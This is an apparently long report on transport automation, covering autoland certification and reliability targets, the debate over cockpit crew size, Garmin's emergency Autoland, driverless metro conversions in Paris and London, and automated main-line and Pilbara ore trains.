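British regulators wanted the risk of a fatal accident during an automatic landing to be below one in ten million. The reliability requirements were under discussion by March 1960. *Breaking through the 10⁶ barrier* (Howard, 1992) cites a paper of that date, which Howard co-wrote for the Air Registration Board. The target probably came from the accident record, with a margin for improvement. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, regulators used that method to set a similar limit for aircraft systems in general, of one accident in ten million flying hours. They then assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, and divided the limit equally among them, which allowed each condition one in a billion per hour.

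Chapter 5 of the FAA circular, numbered AC 20-191, applies similar figures to landing:

| Event | Highest acceptable probability per landing |
|---|---|
| Touching down less than 200 feet beyond the start of the runway | 1 in 1 million |
| Touching down more than 2,700 feet beyond it | 1 in 1 million |
| Landing with the outer wheels more than 70 feet from the centerline of a 150-foot-wide runway | 1 in 1 million |
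| Sinking fast enough at touchdown to reach the structural limit | 1 in 1 million |
| Banking far enough for a wing or engine to touch the ground | 1 in 10 million |
| Losing the whole fail-operational system below 200 feet, with a warning | 1 in 10 million |
| Losing it without a warning | 1 in 1 billion |

Manufacturers can't demonstrate these probabilities by flying. The FAA expects about 100 approaches in a flight-test program, and 100 perfect landings would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3 percent. Showing a rate below one in a million with the same confidence would take 3 million landings in a row within the touchdown area. At 20 landings a day, that is just over 400 years of flying, and one in a billion would take more than 400,000 years. The Trident's 50,000 landings, even if all had been perfect, would have shown only that the rate was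 below 60 in a million.

Manufacturers therefore simulate most of the landings. They run the approach many times on a computer, varying the wind, the aircraft's weight and balance, the slope of the runway and the errors in the radio beam in proportion to how often each value occurs. They then check the simulation against test flights. The FAA's requirements for accepting the simulation as valid include at least four real landings at 80 percent or more of the intended wind limit. Analysts estimate the chance of equipment failure separately by combining the failure rates of the parts.

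The VC10's makers were already using test flights to check predictions in the late 1960s. The third aircraft they tested landed softly but too far down the runway, so they had to reprogram the flare computer to tolerate differences between individual aircraft. They also had to improve their mathematical models of turbulence and of noise in the radio beam. A simulation can't reveal a hazard that its designers left out. Snyder illustrated this danger for NASA in the 1970s, using marginal aircraft designs, in *Advanced Control Technology and Airworthiness Flying Qualities Requirements*. The figure of one in a billion therefore depends on judgment about the model as well as on measurement.

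### Why pilots still land by hand

Autoland accounts for under 1 percent of airline landings, by the usual estimate. That figure seems to come from pilots' experience rather than a published count, and the share must vary by airline and season. It is almost certainly small, for several practical reasons.

An aircraft with autoland can't use it in Category III conditions at every airport. The runway, the aircraft and the crew all need approval, and the FAA warns in its standard wording for flight manuals that certifying the equipment does not by itself approve its use in such weather. The ground before the runway also matters, because the radio altimeter measures height above whatever lies directly below the aircraft. Manufacturers must examine how their systems perform over a steep hill before the runway, or a 20-foot sea wall 200 feet short of it.

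Nearby aircraft and vehicles can distort the ILS radio beams. In fog, controllers keep protected areas around the antennas clear and leave more space between arrivals, so the runway handles fewer flights per hour. They normally don't take these precautions in clear weather, so a crew using autoland has to be ready for the beam to shift. Protecting the beams for every landing would reduce an airport's capacity all day for very little benefit.

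Autoland's original benefit has shrunk at Heathrow. A contributor to the discussion that Easson started recalls that British European Airways, which flew the Tridents, invested in autoland mainly to keep its domestic flights running in fog. Heathrow is now so full that when fog slows traffic, domestic flights are the first to be delayed or canceled.

Most manual landings take place in winds that autoland could handle. Flight tests typically cover headwinds of 25 knots, crosswinds of 15 and tailwinds of 10. The later model of the VC10 had clearance for 25-knot winds, which covered more than 98 percent of the winds at Heathrow. But pilots still have to land the aircraft when the wind exceeds the limits, and they need practice to do it. Bainbridge observed that manual skill decays without use, and if an airline landed automatically whenever it could, its pilots would land manually only in the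 worst winds.

During an automatic landing, the crew must still confirm that the equipment on the aircraft and on the ground is working, follow each change of mode and be ready to take over within seconds. Landing by hand may be easier on a clear day. The VC10's airline asked its pilots to use autoland in good weather to gain confidence, but their reactions were not always positive. The system sometimes behaved erratically or disconnected, so some pilots probably had good reason to distrust it.

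Head-up displays have given airlines another way to land in fog. They project guidance onto a transparent screen in front of the pilot, who flies the landing by hand while looking toward the runway. The FAA holds them to the same touchdown limits as automatic systems. Because pilots differ, it typically asks that a new design be tested in at least 1,000 simulated landings and 100 real ones, flown by people of varying experience. Head-up displays in effect revive the method American officials favored in the 1950s, and they keep pilots in practice.

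Autoland was always meant to be supervised, so none of this history shows a lag in unattended use. Under the FAA's criteria, up to 5 percent of test approaches may end in a go-around, which the crew has to start. The pilot must also be able to disconnect the autopilot and land or climb away if the whole system fails. No certified airliner system does all of this alone in all the conditions airlines fly in, so unattended landing has no capability date yet. Regulators permitted supervised landings in fog roughly as soon as manufacturers could show that their equipment was reliable enough. In clear weather, airlines have no reason to hurry, because automation would save them money only if it let them carry fewer pilots.

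### From three people in the cockpit to two

Airlines have reduced their crews before, although autoland had little to do with it. The Trident flew with a crew of three. On many large airliners, the third person was a flight engineer, who managed the engines, fuel, electrical power and cabin pressure from a separate panel. Manufacturers gradually automated this work and moved the remaining controls and warnings within the pilots' reach.

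Labor agreements kept a third person in the cockpit of aircraft that didn't need one. Boeing designed the 737, which entered service in 1968, for two pilots, but United and some other American airlines flew it with three for more than a decade under agreements with their pilots. Other airlines flew it with two. In 1981 a presidential task force concluded that two pilots could safely fly the coming generation of larger airliners, and the main American pilots' union, which had agreed to accept the result, dropped its opposition. Flight engineers stayed on older aircraft until the airlines retired the planes, much as elevator operators stayed in older buildings.

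The second pilot is harder to replace. Machines can increasingly do some of the job, such as flying and talking on the radio, but the second pilot also catches the first one's mistakes and takes over if the first one collapses. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, commissioned a study of two ways to fly with fewer pilots at the controls. In the more modest version, one pilot would fly the cruise alone while the other rested. In the other, one pilot would fly the whole trip, with help from the ground and a more capable cockpit. EASA reports that researchers used an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024 to test how a reduced crew affects workload and decisions.

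The study concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that one pilot in the cruise was as safe as two. A lone pilot might fall ill or fall asleep unnoticed, and the resting pilot would need time to become fully alert after being woken. Nobody would cross-check the lone pilot's actions, and a pilot alone for hours would also need to leave the controls to use the toilet. EASA responded by concentrating on better cockpit technology for crews of two, so that it can gather evidence there before reconsidering smaller crews. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* lists the systems EASA wants first, including ones that monitor the pilot's health and help with workload.

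Pilots' unions had opposed the plan from the start. The European Cockpit Association argues that taking highly qualified people off the flight deck removes a safeguard, and that safety tends to suffer when economic gain comes first. FLYER reported that the association welcomed the study's finding. AFM's *European Regulator Halts Single Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* (2025) reports that the American union ALPA also campaigned against smaller crews, and predicts that Airbus will continue its research anyway.

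In 2026 airlines still fly with two pilots. The unions are defending jobs as well as passengers, as rail unions do in similar disputes over train crews, but they may still be right about sleep and sudden illness. The study found only that equal safety could not be shown with today's cockpits, and a better cockpit might change the answer. Even then, fatal accidents with two pilots are so rare that no feasible trial could show directly that one pilot is as safe. The case for one pilot would again depend on simulation and on experience with both pilots still aboard.

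### Emergency landings in small aircraft

Small aircraft often have only one pilot, and if that pilot collapses, there may be nobody to land the plane. The avionics company Garmin introduced a system for this emergency in 2019. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself. It then chooses an airport, flies there, lands and stops on the runway. The FAA certified it for three types of aircraft in 2020, and more than 1,700 aircraft now have it, according to King Air Magazine.

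This emergency system received permission within about a year of its introduction, even though it lands with nobody able to step in. The standard of proof can be lower because the system is rarely needed and the alternative is usually a crash. Suppose a lone pilot collapses once in a million flights and the system then fails one time in a hundred. That would cause one accident in 100 million flights. If the same system landed every flight, it would fail on one flight in a hundred. Permission for emergency use is therefore weak evidence that such a system is ready for routine use.

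Garmin Autoland was first used in a real emergency on December 20, 2025. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado (McMillin, *Super King Air 200 Deploys Garmin Autoland During Depressurization*). The pilot also lost contact with air traffic control, the FAA told ABC News (*Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use*, 2025). The system activated automatically and landed the aircraft safely near Denver.

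Both pilots were conscious throughout and supervised the landing. FLYING's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test* reports that they could have disengaged the system but chose to monitor it because the flying conditions were complex. *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (Thurber, 2025) reports that the aircraft flew on to Oklahoma City the next day at 11,000 feet, less than half the altitude at which it had lost pressure.

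## Metro lines without drivers

Some metro trains carry passengers with no staff aboard, which no airliner does. This is easier on a metro because the trains have the track to themselves and can usually stop if something goes wrong. Cities have had such lines since the early 1980s. Yet *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025), a survey by the International Association of Public Transport (UITP), reports that only 14 percent of the world's metro lines ran this way at the end of 2023. On most of the others, someone still sits in the cab, often in a train that drives itself.

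### What the driver does

The railway industry uses grades of automation (GoA) to describe which tasks the staff on a train still perform. Bull, in *The Political Myth of the Driverless Tube Train*, sets out the grades roughly as follows:

| Grade | Starting the train | Driving and stopping | Closing the doors | Dealing with disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoA1 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Driver |
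| GoA2 | Driver or automatic | Automatic | Driver | Driver |
| GoA3 | Automatic | Automatic | Attendant or automatic | Attendant |
| GoA4 | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |

At GoA1 the equipment only enforces signals and speed limits. At GoA2 the driver typically closes the doors and presses a button, and the train drives itself to the next station. The driver also watches the track for people and leads passengers to safety if the train gets stuck in a tunnel. A GoA3 attendant can still help with an evacuation but may be anywhere on the train, so something else has to keep people off the track. At GoA4 passengers can talk to a control room, but staff have to reach a stranded train from elsewhere on the line.

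A GoA4 line therefore still has people watching it. On line 14 of the Paris Metro, two or three supervisors in a control room manage all the trains. In *Les vertus silencieuses du management de la ligne 14*, the line's director, Dunant (2008), writes that if a train breaks down, the nearest supervisor out on the line hurries through the tunnel to drive it by hand. The trains are still unattended, because nobody supervises the driving of each one.

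### How a train drives itself

The basic method is more than sixty years old. *Subway Train Is Automatic*, a November 1960 article in the trade journal Railway Signaling and Communications, describes a test train in Brooklyn that picked up pulses of current from the rails. One pulse rate made it accelerate to 29 mph and hold that speed. Near the next station, it crossed onto rails with a slower pulse and dropped to 5 mph. The last stretch had no pulse, so the train braked and stopped within 5 feet of its mark. A coded signal from a wire loop between the rails then opened the doors. Since the train braked whenever it received no pulses, a loss of signal would also stop it.

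Signaling also has to keep trains apart. Older systems divide the track into fixed blocks and allow one train in each. A train at 30 mph that slows by 3 mph every second needs 10 seconds and 220 feet to stop. If the blocks are 600 feet long, it may have to start braking 820 feet behind the train in front, because it can't enter that train's block even if only the far end is occupied. With moving-block signaling, trains continually report their positions by radio and a computer calculates how close each can safely get to the next, so the gap can shrink to 220 feet plus a safety margin. Trains with drivers can use this system too, so a city can fit more trains onto a line without removing the drivers.

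Neither technology can detect a person on the track. Platform doors, which open only when a train is standing behind them, keep people off it at stations. Operators can instead install sensors that detect an intruder and stop the trains. International Railway Journal's *UITP forecasts 2200km of automated metros by 2025* reported that 85 percent of stations on automated lines had platform doors, and that only 14 percent of those opened since 2006 relied on intrusion detection.

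### From mail trains to passenger trains

The first unattended trains under London carried mail. The Post Office Railway opened in 1927 and ran for 6½ miles, according to London Reconnections' *Automatic for the People*. In 1935 the Ministry of Transport rejected a proposal to run a short passenger shuttle to Aldwych station without staff. Officials worried about emergencies, such as smoke appearing with nobody there to deal with it. At the time, a driver who needed help had to clip a telephone to wires on the tunnel wall, and passengers had no obvious way to call anyone, so London Transport could not yet run the shuttle safely without staff.

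New York's transit authority built its Brooklyn test train for the 42nd Street shuttle, which runs less than half a mile between Times Square and Grand Central. In 1959 the authority's chairman, Charles Patterson, estimated that automating the shuttle would cost $1 million and save $150,000 a year, repaying the cost in about seven years. He thought automating the whole subway could eliminate the jobs of 90 percent of its 3,100 train operators. Michael Quill, the president of the Transport Workers Union, promised to fight the plan.

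By late 1960 Patterson was planning to keep a conductor or attendant aboard. The automated shuttle opened in January 1962, a date the New York Transit Museum confirms, with a motorman on standby as a compromise with the union. There was also a technical reason to have one, because the 1,500 satisfactory test runs Patterson reported could not rule out a failure rate of 2 per thousand, even if every run had been perfect. A fire ended the trial in 1964. Forty years later, New York planned to automate the L line with an operator still in the front cab, but the union campaigned against the plan because conductors would lose their jobs, according to METRO Magazine's *N.Y. transit union protests computerized subway control* (2004).

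London tested automatic trains on the District line in 1963 and on part of the Central line in 1964, Londonist reports. The Victoria line opened in 1968 with trains that drove themselves with an operator aboard. The purpose was to carry more people, and the operators were among the best paid on the Underground, according to *ATO*, a talk by Clark (2019), engineering director of Transport for London (TfL), which runs the Underground.

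Those operators frequently had to step in to keep trains from running past the platform. If the electric brake was too weak on one car, the system switched it off on all of them, and the air brakes often took over too slowly to stop the train at its mark. London Reconnections says the problem persisted for most of the trains' working lives. On one early trip, the train would not start, so the operator got out to check the doors, and it left without him.

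In January 1980 London Transport ran a Central line train with no crew and no paying passengers, and a newspaper ran a headline promising driverless trains by 1990. Other cities opened unattended lines first, Kobe in Japan in 1981 and Lille in France in 1983, both with small trains on newly built track.

Paris opened line 14, a full-size driverless metro line in the middle of a major city, on October 15, 1998. Dunant calls it a world first. The equipment was working by 1997, and engineers spent the remaining time refining it, so the line was allowed to run without drivers within about a year of being able to. Because the line was new, nobody lost a driving job on it. RATP, the metro operator, offered drivers from other lines promotion to supervisor. According to Dunant, these former drivers solved most of the problems remaining in the tests within days of arriving.

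### Converting Paris line 1

Line 1 was much harder to automate. It was the oldest and busiest line in Paris, with 25 stations and about 750,000 passengers a day, and RATP had to keep it open. Churchill (2012), who managed the project, explains in *The automation of Paris subway line 1 contributes to on-going modernisation* why the company chose it anyway. People on the track and passengers blocking the doors caused 72 percent of the line's delays, and platform doors would prevent many of these delays. The control equipment was also due for replacement, and some of the signaling dated from 1956 (Fourtune, Churchill and colleagues, 2012, *Automation of Paris' oldest metro line*). The trains were much newer, but RATP could move them to line 4, which needed replacements.

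The conversion cost €600 million, with €400 million spent on trains, €150 million on control and communications, and the rest on installing platform doors, according to Rail Engineer's *Paris Metro Line 1*. RATP would have had to spend much of this eventually on one line or the other. Dunant argued that modernizing a line with drivers costs almost as much as making it unattended, because the control systems have become so similar. If so, the extra cost of running without drivers was far below €600 million.

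The platform doors were the cheapest part of the project but caused the most trouble. Workers had to strengthen and raise century-old platforms at night, then close each station for a weekend while the concrete dried. They installed 954 doors, according to ITS International's *Paris metro world first inaugurated today*. At curved platforms, a passenger could get trapped between the train and the closed platform doors. With no driver to watch for this, RATP fitted emergency release bars, and laser sensors where the gaps were widest. RATP advertised the project as a conversion without interruption. CLEARSY's *Opening and closing Screen Doors Line 1 Paris* (2020) disputes this, saying that sections of the line closed at certain times, such as Sunday mornings, for periods of up to several months. Churchill acknowledges such closures and says they affected 0.7 percent of passengers.

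From November 3, 2011, unattended trains ran among trains with drivers. In the depots and at the ends of the line, drivers on foot had to cross tracks where trains could now move by themselves, so RATP marked zones where walking was forbidden. Line 1's peak service dropped to 79 percent of scheduled trains that November, compared with an average of 91.5 percent for 2011, but recovered to 91 percent by the fourth week of 2012, as Île-de-France Mobilités' *Comité ligne 1* (2012) shows. The last drivers left the line at the end of 2012.

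RATP began explaining the program to staff and unions in 2002 and signed a first agreement with the unions in July 2004, five months before the regional transport authority approved the project. It signed two more in December 2007, one of them on drivers' jobs. The line's 250 to 300 drivers could move to another line, stay until the conversion finished and then retire, or train for more senior work in the control room or stations. Fourtune and colleagues write that RATP committed to the scheme only once it had settled these questions. It could offer such generous terms because it needed drivers for growing services elsewhere on the network.

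When a suburban line failed on January 9, 2012, and its passengers crowded onto line 1, RATP could add trains without finding more drivers. That evening it ran 32 trains instead of the scheduled 16. The company also expected the shortest interval between trains to fall from 105 to 85 seconds, which would raise the maximum from 34 trains an hour to 42. It predicted that the added investment would pay for itself in under ten years, but TfL later put the payback at 15 years.

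### Why London's trains still have operators

London politicians have repeatedly promised driverless trains. As mayor in 2010, Boris Johnson said he would rather spend the money on capacity. As prime minister in 2020, he wanted to make driverless trains a condition of the government's pandemic funding for TfL. The June 2021 settlement was weaker, requiring progress toward GoA3 (with an attendant on every train) on at least one line, and only if the business case was good enough.

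TfL had already worked out the business case for the whole network in August 2020. Its estimates, which leaked that autumn, put the cost of full GoA4 conversion at more than £7 billion, according to Transport Network's *Driverless London Underground offers 'poor value for money'*. Extra revenue and savings would have recovered only about a fifth of that, leaving a net cost of £5.6 billion. TfL was in a dispute with the government at the time and had reason to stress the difficulties, though it also had reason to want fewer staff who could stop the trains by striking. It did find that driverless operation offered reasonable value as part of a complete upgrade of a line and its trains.

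A rough calculation for the Piccadilly line supports the same conclusion. London Reconnections assumed four drivers for each of 100 trains, at £60,000 a year each, so removing them all would save £24 million a year. If converting the line cost £1 billion, the savings on wages alone would take more than 40 years to cover it.

London's tunnels add to the problem. *Driverless Trains on London Underground* (Hawkins, 2020) summarizes the leaked document's comparison with Paris, where Line 1 runs just below the street in wide two-track tunnels and its stations are close together. London's deep lines run through narrow single-track tunnels with no walkway, and some stations are far apart. TfL concluded that it would still need an attendant on each train to deal with problems, which would cancel most of the savings on staff. Bull estimates that widening the tunnels instead would cost many billions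 of pounds for the Central line alone.

Old stations are another obstacle. Bank station's platforms curve so sharply that platform doors are almost impossible to install. At Turnham Green, District and Piccadilly trains may use the same platforms but have their doors in different places, so platform doors that fitted one would block the other.

London's Docklands Light Railway, which supporters of driverless trains often cite, has run without drivers since the 1980s and has no platform doors. Every train carries an attendant, who now works from the front on crowded parts of the line to keep passengers safe. The regulator would require platform doors if the line were built today.

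Johnson argued in 2020 that London should stop being a prisoner of the unions. But an unattended line is still vulnerable to strikes, because it depends on a few people in the control room. Dunant, whose line had never closed for a strike, said it would have to close if nearly all its supervisors walked out. London's unions oppose driverless trains, but the plans failed because they cost too much, before the unions had much to fight.

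TfL abandoned the study in 2024, when Mayor Sadiq Khan said the change would cost billions of pounds per line, according to Time Out's *TfL has officially axed plans for driverless tube trains in London* (2024). In a May 2026 reply quoted by clondoner92 (2026), TfL still said that driverless operation needs platform doors as well as suitable trains and signaling. Most lines now run at GoA2, which provides most of the extra capacity without any of this rebuilding.

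### How far unattended lines have spread

At the end of 2023, 60 cities had 2,279 kilometers of GoA4 metro, or 11 percent of the world's total metro length, according to UITP. GoA4 lines made up 14 percent of all metro lines, or roughly 116. Five years earlier there were 64 lines and 1,026 kilometers, according to UITP's *World Report on Metro Automation* (2020). Totals vary with what counts as a metro, and Rollingstock World's *Length of driverless metro lines can more than double by 2030* gives only 1,686 kilometers for 2023, from another study that UITP took part in. RATP Dev's *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro* gives more than 2,300 kilometers for 2026, about 1,000 of them in China.

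Nearly all of these lines were new. Bull, writing after the 2021 funding settlement, counted only four conversions to full automation among more than 100 metro systems built before 2000. Paris has since finished converting Line 4, and Madrid is converting Line 6. Even if ten old lines had been converted by the end of 2023, they would have made up less than a tenth of all unattended lines.

The economics of new lines explain much of this. Dunant estimated that the tunnels and stations of a new line cost about ten times as much as its trains, and the trains about ten times as much as the control system. Automation therefore adds very little to the total cost, and engineers can design doors, walkways and straight platforms from the start. Adding these features to an old line means rebuilding stations and tunnels that people use every day.

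### Safety and staffing

Paris line 4 switched entirely to unattended trains in December 2023. RATP Dev, the RATP subsidiary that sells the group's expertise abroad, reports that incidents of people on the track fell to zero in 2024 and that peak service rose from 91 to 102 percent of the planned level. The drop in incidents is stronger evidence for platform doors than for removing drivers. Dunant likewise attributed line 14's safety gain to equipment such as the doors rather than to automation itself. Platform doors can also be used on trains with staff aboard, as on London's Jubilee line, which has doors at some stations and an operator on every train.

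Unattended trains do have accidents. In June 2019 a train on Yokohama's Kanazawa Seaside Line set off in the wrong direction and hit a buffer stop, injuring more than a dozen people. RATP had tried to rule out such failures on line 1 by listing every safety task a driver performed and requiring the new system to do each one better. This standard is demanding, but like the autoland simulations, it covers only what the engineers thought of.

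The effect on staffing is easier to measure. Before the conversion, Dunant expected about 60 supervisors on line 1 to replace some 300 drivers. RATP forecast that the cost of running a car a given distance would fall by 30 percent. Unattended lines still employ many people. Line 14 had about 290 staff in 2008, including those in its stations and maintenance workshops.

### Permission or rebuilding

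Officials rarely held back a train that was ready to run alone. The British ministry's refusal in 1935 came decades before such a train existed, and Paris let line 14 open about a year after its equipment worked. Regulators do make conversions more expensive. Britain, for example, requires platform doors for unattended operation (GoA4), while some automated lines elsewhere run without them. But even without that rule, London would still have tunnels with no room to walk beside a train.

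Labor agreements mattered more in some cities than in others. The New York union probably kept a motorman on the shuttle. In Paris, the talks over drivers' jobs overlapped with years of engineering work, so they may have added little to the delay.

The main obstacle was the cost of rebuilding. Cities open new lines without drivers but keep drivers on old ones, and they tend to convert an old line only when its equipment wears out. Trains and signals last for 30 or 40 years, so a city that doesn't convert a line when it replaces them may wait decades for another chance. The Piccadilly line's new trains are due to enter service between December 2026 and June 2027, but TfL canceled the new signaling during the pandemic because it lacked money, and the trains will still have operators.

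## Why main-line trains still have drivers

A metro operator can keep people off the track with tunnels and platform doors. Main lines run for hundreds of kilometers in the open, where drivers encounter trespassers, animals, fallen trees and cars stuck on level crossings. Express trains share the line with freight trains that take much longer to stop, and a single trip may involve more than one signaling system.

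The track usually has one owner and the trains several others, which makes automation harder to pay for. The track's owner would have to buy much of the new signaling, while the train companies would save the wages. Equipping the trains would bring little benefit until the track was equipped too, and vice versa.

Wet leaves and ice are another difficulty because an automatic system decides when to brake by assuming how quickly the train will slow down. Clark noted in his 2019 talk that railways rely on drivers to judge how slippery the rails are and adjust. The Victoria line could largely ignore this problem because it is underground.

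### What a driver's eyes add

Railways have signals because a fast train can't stop within the distance its driver can see. A passenger train traveling at 160 km/h (44.4 m/s) would need about 940 meters to stop if its brakes took one second to act and then slowed it at 1.1 m/s², the full braking rate of a train in a recent Dutch trial. It would cover 44 meters before the brakes acted and another 898 meters while braking (the speed squared divided by twice the braking rate). A driver would probably take longer than a second to react, and many trains brake less sharply.

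If the driver sees a person on the track 400 meters ahead, which would be optimistic at night or on a curve, the train will still be going about 124 km/h when it reaches that point. To stop in time, it would have to be traveling at about 100 km/h or less when the driver sees the person.

At full speed, a driver watching the track can seldom prevent a collision, but braking makes the impact less severe and the horn gives people a chance to get clear. Drivers can do more at low speed, near stations and in yards. They also report trees on the neighboring track, and after a collision they can inspect the train and look after the passengers. A machine that replaced the driver would need to do all of this, but it would not need to stop in time for every obstacle, because drivers can't do that either.

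### Automatic driving with someone in the cab

In March 2018, a Thameslink train stopped itself at St Pancras station, on the 5-kilometer central section where Thameslink trains cross London with one track in each direction. Govia Thameslink Railway's *World-first for ATO on mainline railway* describes this as the first automatic driving in main-line passenger service to use the European Train Control System (ETCS). ETCS is a standard signaling system that sends each train its speed limit and the distance it may travel, and displays both in the cab. The driver checked the platform, closed the doors and switched automatic driving back on, much as on a metro line at GoA2 (with a driver supervising).

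Thameslink adopted automatic train operation (ATO) to fit more trains through its busy central section. *Insights into the implementation of ATO on Thameslink* (Dorka and Thomas, 2022) puts the wider program of track, signaling and power upgrades at £2.4 billion. Rail Engineer explains that metro signaling would also have worked in the center, but the trains continue onto main lines where the European Train Control System (ETCS) was planned, and equipping them with both systems made no sense.

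Thameslink trains still have drivers in 2026. By October 2023, drivers had made 100,000 trips through the section with the new signaling. One of them told Govia Thameslink Railway that the display showed what was ahead for up to about 2,000 meters, which is much farther than anyone can see along a track in central London.

Between 2018 and 2021, Deutsche Bahn, the German national railway, introduced the same combination on Hamburg's suburban railway, according to Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Digital S-Bahn Hamburg*. At Bergedorf station, the driver switched the train to fully automatic mode, and the control center sent it into a yard and back to the station in the other direction. Deutsche Bahn's project leader told Railway Gazette that ETCS might eventually raise capacity by up to 30 percent. In Finland, a train with a driver aboard stopped itself from 100 km/h within 30 to 80 centimeters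 of its stopping point, according to Railway News' *Siemens Mobility Completes GoA2 ETCS Stops with High Accuracy in Finland*.

Since March 2024, the Japanese railway JR Kyushu has run automatic trains on the Kashii Line near Fukuoka, a route with level crossings. An attendant rides in the front cab to stop the train in an emergency and lead passengers to safety, but does not need a driver's license. Attendants are easier to find and train than drivers, but each train still carries the same number of staff and its operation is still supervised.

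These projects leave little doubt that a machine can drive a main-line train between stations, but none of them tried to replace the person who watches the track and deals with emergencies.

### Trials of obstacle detection and remote driving

The Dutch railway NS and the Spanish train builder CAF tested technology to replace the driver's vision between June and September 2025. A modified passenger train made 49 automatic runs between Hengelo and Enschede, in ordinary traffic but without passengers. Braakman, Lammers and colleagues (2026) report in *Results of automatically stabling a train* that it covered about 392 kilometers, always with a safety driver aboard.

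The train kept to a timetable, coupled to other trains and shut itself down. It stopped at least 15 meters short of other trains and of the buffers at the end of the track. A remote driver in Utrecht could stop it and then drive it. The safety driver had to step in several times early on, for example when the train failed to restart after a station stop. It also slowed unnecessarily at stations because it treated people standing behind the platform safety line as in danger.

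Detection range was the main limitation. In good daylight, the stereo camera reliably detected a person at up to 50 meters, and a laser scanner combined with a zoom camera did so at up to 70 meters. Braakman and colleagues calculated that this was enough to stop from 34 km/h, although the train reached 80 km/h during the trial. The table extends their calculation to higher speeds and compares 70 meters with the 400 meters assumed for a driver, using the same braking rate and one-second delay for both.

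| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Speed at the obstacle if detected at 70 m | Speed at the obstacle if seen at 400 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 km/h | 50 m | Stops in time | Stops in time |
| 80 km/h | 247 m | 71 km/h | Stops in time |
| 125 km/h | 583 m | 121 km/h | 72 km/h |
| 160 km/h | 942 m | 158 km/h | 124 km/h |

The sensors were therefore much worse than a driver at 80 km/h, and not good enough for the route's 125 km/h limit. The team also tested them in favorable conditions, not at night or in snow, and used a mannequin in a reflective vest as the person in the range tests. They made at least ten runs with the mannequin. Even ten detections in ten runs would be consistent with missing about one person in four.

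Yards are a more realistic place to start. The speed limit in the Dutch yard was 20 km/h, and at that speed the train could stop in 20 meters, well within the camera's range. No passengers are aboard, and an unnecessary stop causes less trouble there than on a busy line. Moving empty trains in and out of yards is a separate job from passenger service, and its capability date may come years earlier.

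A German project has worked on the same job. Siemens, Deutsche Bahn and their partners announced in September 2026 that a modified train had prepared itself for service, left its depot and run to its departure station without a driver, using sensors and a digital map to detect obstacles. Claij (2026) reports in *Siemens toont haalbaarheid van volledig autonome trein* that a Siemens executive concluded that fully automatic operation on open track is achievable. A trip from a depot to a station is weak evidence for that. Claij also reports that NS and CAF made a similar trip of a few kilometers near Groningen in 2023.

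### The driverless ore trains of Western Australia

Driverless trains already cover long distances in the Pilbara, a remote region of Western Australia. The mining company Rio Tinto runs them on about 1,700 kilometers of its own track, from 16 mines to the coast. Each train is about 2.4 kilometers long and carries about 28,000 tonnes of iron ore.

Drivers were unusually expensive on this railway. A train typically stopped three times per journey to change drivers, which added more than an hour, according to Rio Tinto's *How did one of the world's largest robots end up here?* (2019). The company also drove them a total of 1.5 million kilometers a year to and from their trains. Because Rio Tinto owned both the track and the trains, it would pay for the whole system, called AutoHaul, and keep all the savings.

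The greatest benefit was probably extra ore. International Railway Journal reported that when the program fell behind, Rio Tinto cut its 2017 ore forecast from 350 million tonnes to between 330 and 340 million, a reduction of 3 to 6 percent. Rail haulage cost only about $2 a ton, so spending less on wages could not have saved much per ton.

AutoHaul combines ETCS with automatic driving, and staff in Perth, 1,500 kilometers away, monitor the trains. *Heavy Haul Freight Transportation System*, by Yusuf, MacDonald and colleagues at Hitachi, which supplied AutoHaul, describes how it protects the 42 crossings on public roads and highways. Lasers detect anything left on the crossing, and the system stops the train. Cameras let staff in Perth see what is there, and streetlights come on whenever the crossing operates. Another 61 private crossings serve farms and utilities, and Rio Tinto trained their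 users in new procedures. Counting both kinds, the network has roughly one crossing every 17 kilometers. Britain's main-line network has about 6,000 on some 16,000 kilometers of route, or one every 2.7 kilometers.

Between crossings, AutoHaul does much less to replace the driver's eyes. Australia's rail safety regulator, ONRSR, lists among Rio Tinto's safety projects a feasibility study of cameras that would recognize people and other obstructions on the track, so the trains have evidently been running without such a system. That is easier to accept in a desert than in a suburb, and a loaded ore train could rarely stop in time anyway.

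### AutoHaul's delays and results

Rio Tinto expected in 2012 to spend US$518 million, run the first driverless train in 2014 and finish a year later, according to *Rio Tinto plans world-first driverless rail network* (2012). Testing began in 2014 but went slowly. Engineering News' *World’s biggest robots delay dims zeal to automate mine trains* reports that the head of the company's iron-ore business admitted in 2016 that it had underestimated the mechanical work and was still working through software upgrades. Rival miners held off after seeing these delays. BHP and Fortescue said they had no plans for driverless trains, and Roy Hill was not yet convinced that the returns justified the risk.

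The approved budget eventually reached US$940 million, 81 percent above the original figure, according to iTnews' *Rio Tinto's robot train budget soars above $1bn*. The first run without a driver aboard covered nearly 100 kilometers in October 2017. On most other trips, the trains drove themselves while a driver watched.

ONRSR approved driverless running across the network on May 16, 2018, about seven months after the first driverless run. The first driverless ore delivery followed in July, and the system was in full use by December, about seven months after approval. AutoHaul was already late in 2016, when Rio Tinto was still preparing to submit it for approval, so the regulator could not have caused that earlier delay.

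Approval was still one of the biggest challenges, according to Lido Costa, the project's principal engineer. Independent experts in France, Italy, England and Australia had to sign off on the system's safety, according to National Rail Skills Hub's *Rio Tinto’s driverless train system was a world first in rail technology*. Costa's team had taken the regulator on test runs during development, which may have shortened the final wait. The company planned for no job losses, and it kept drivers to move trains in yards and recover broken-down ones.

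Yusuf and colleagues report that 98 percent of the equipped locomotives now run automatically and that the trains have covered more than 11 million kilometers without drivers. Rio Tinto has also extended the system to a new mine along a 166-kilometer branch, according to Global Railway Review's *First fully digitally automated AutoHaul network connects Australian mine to port*.

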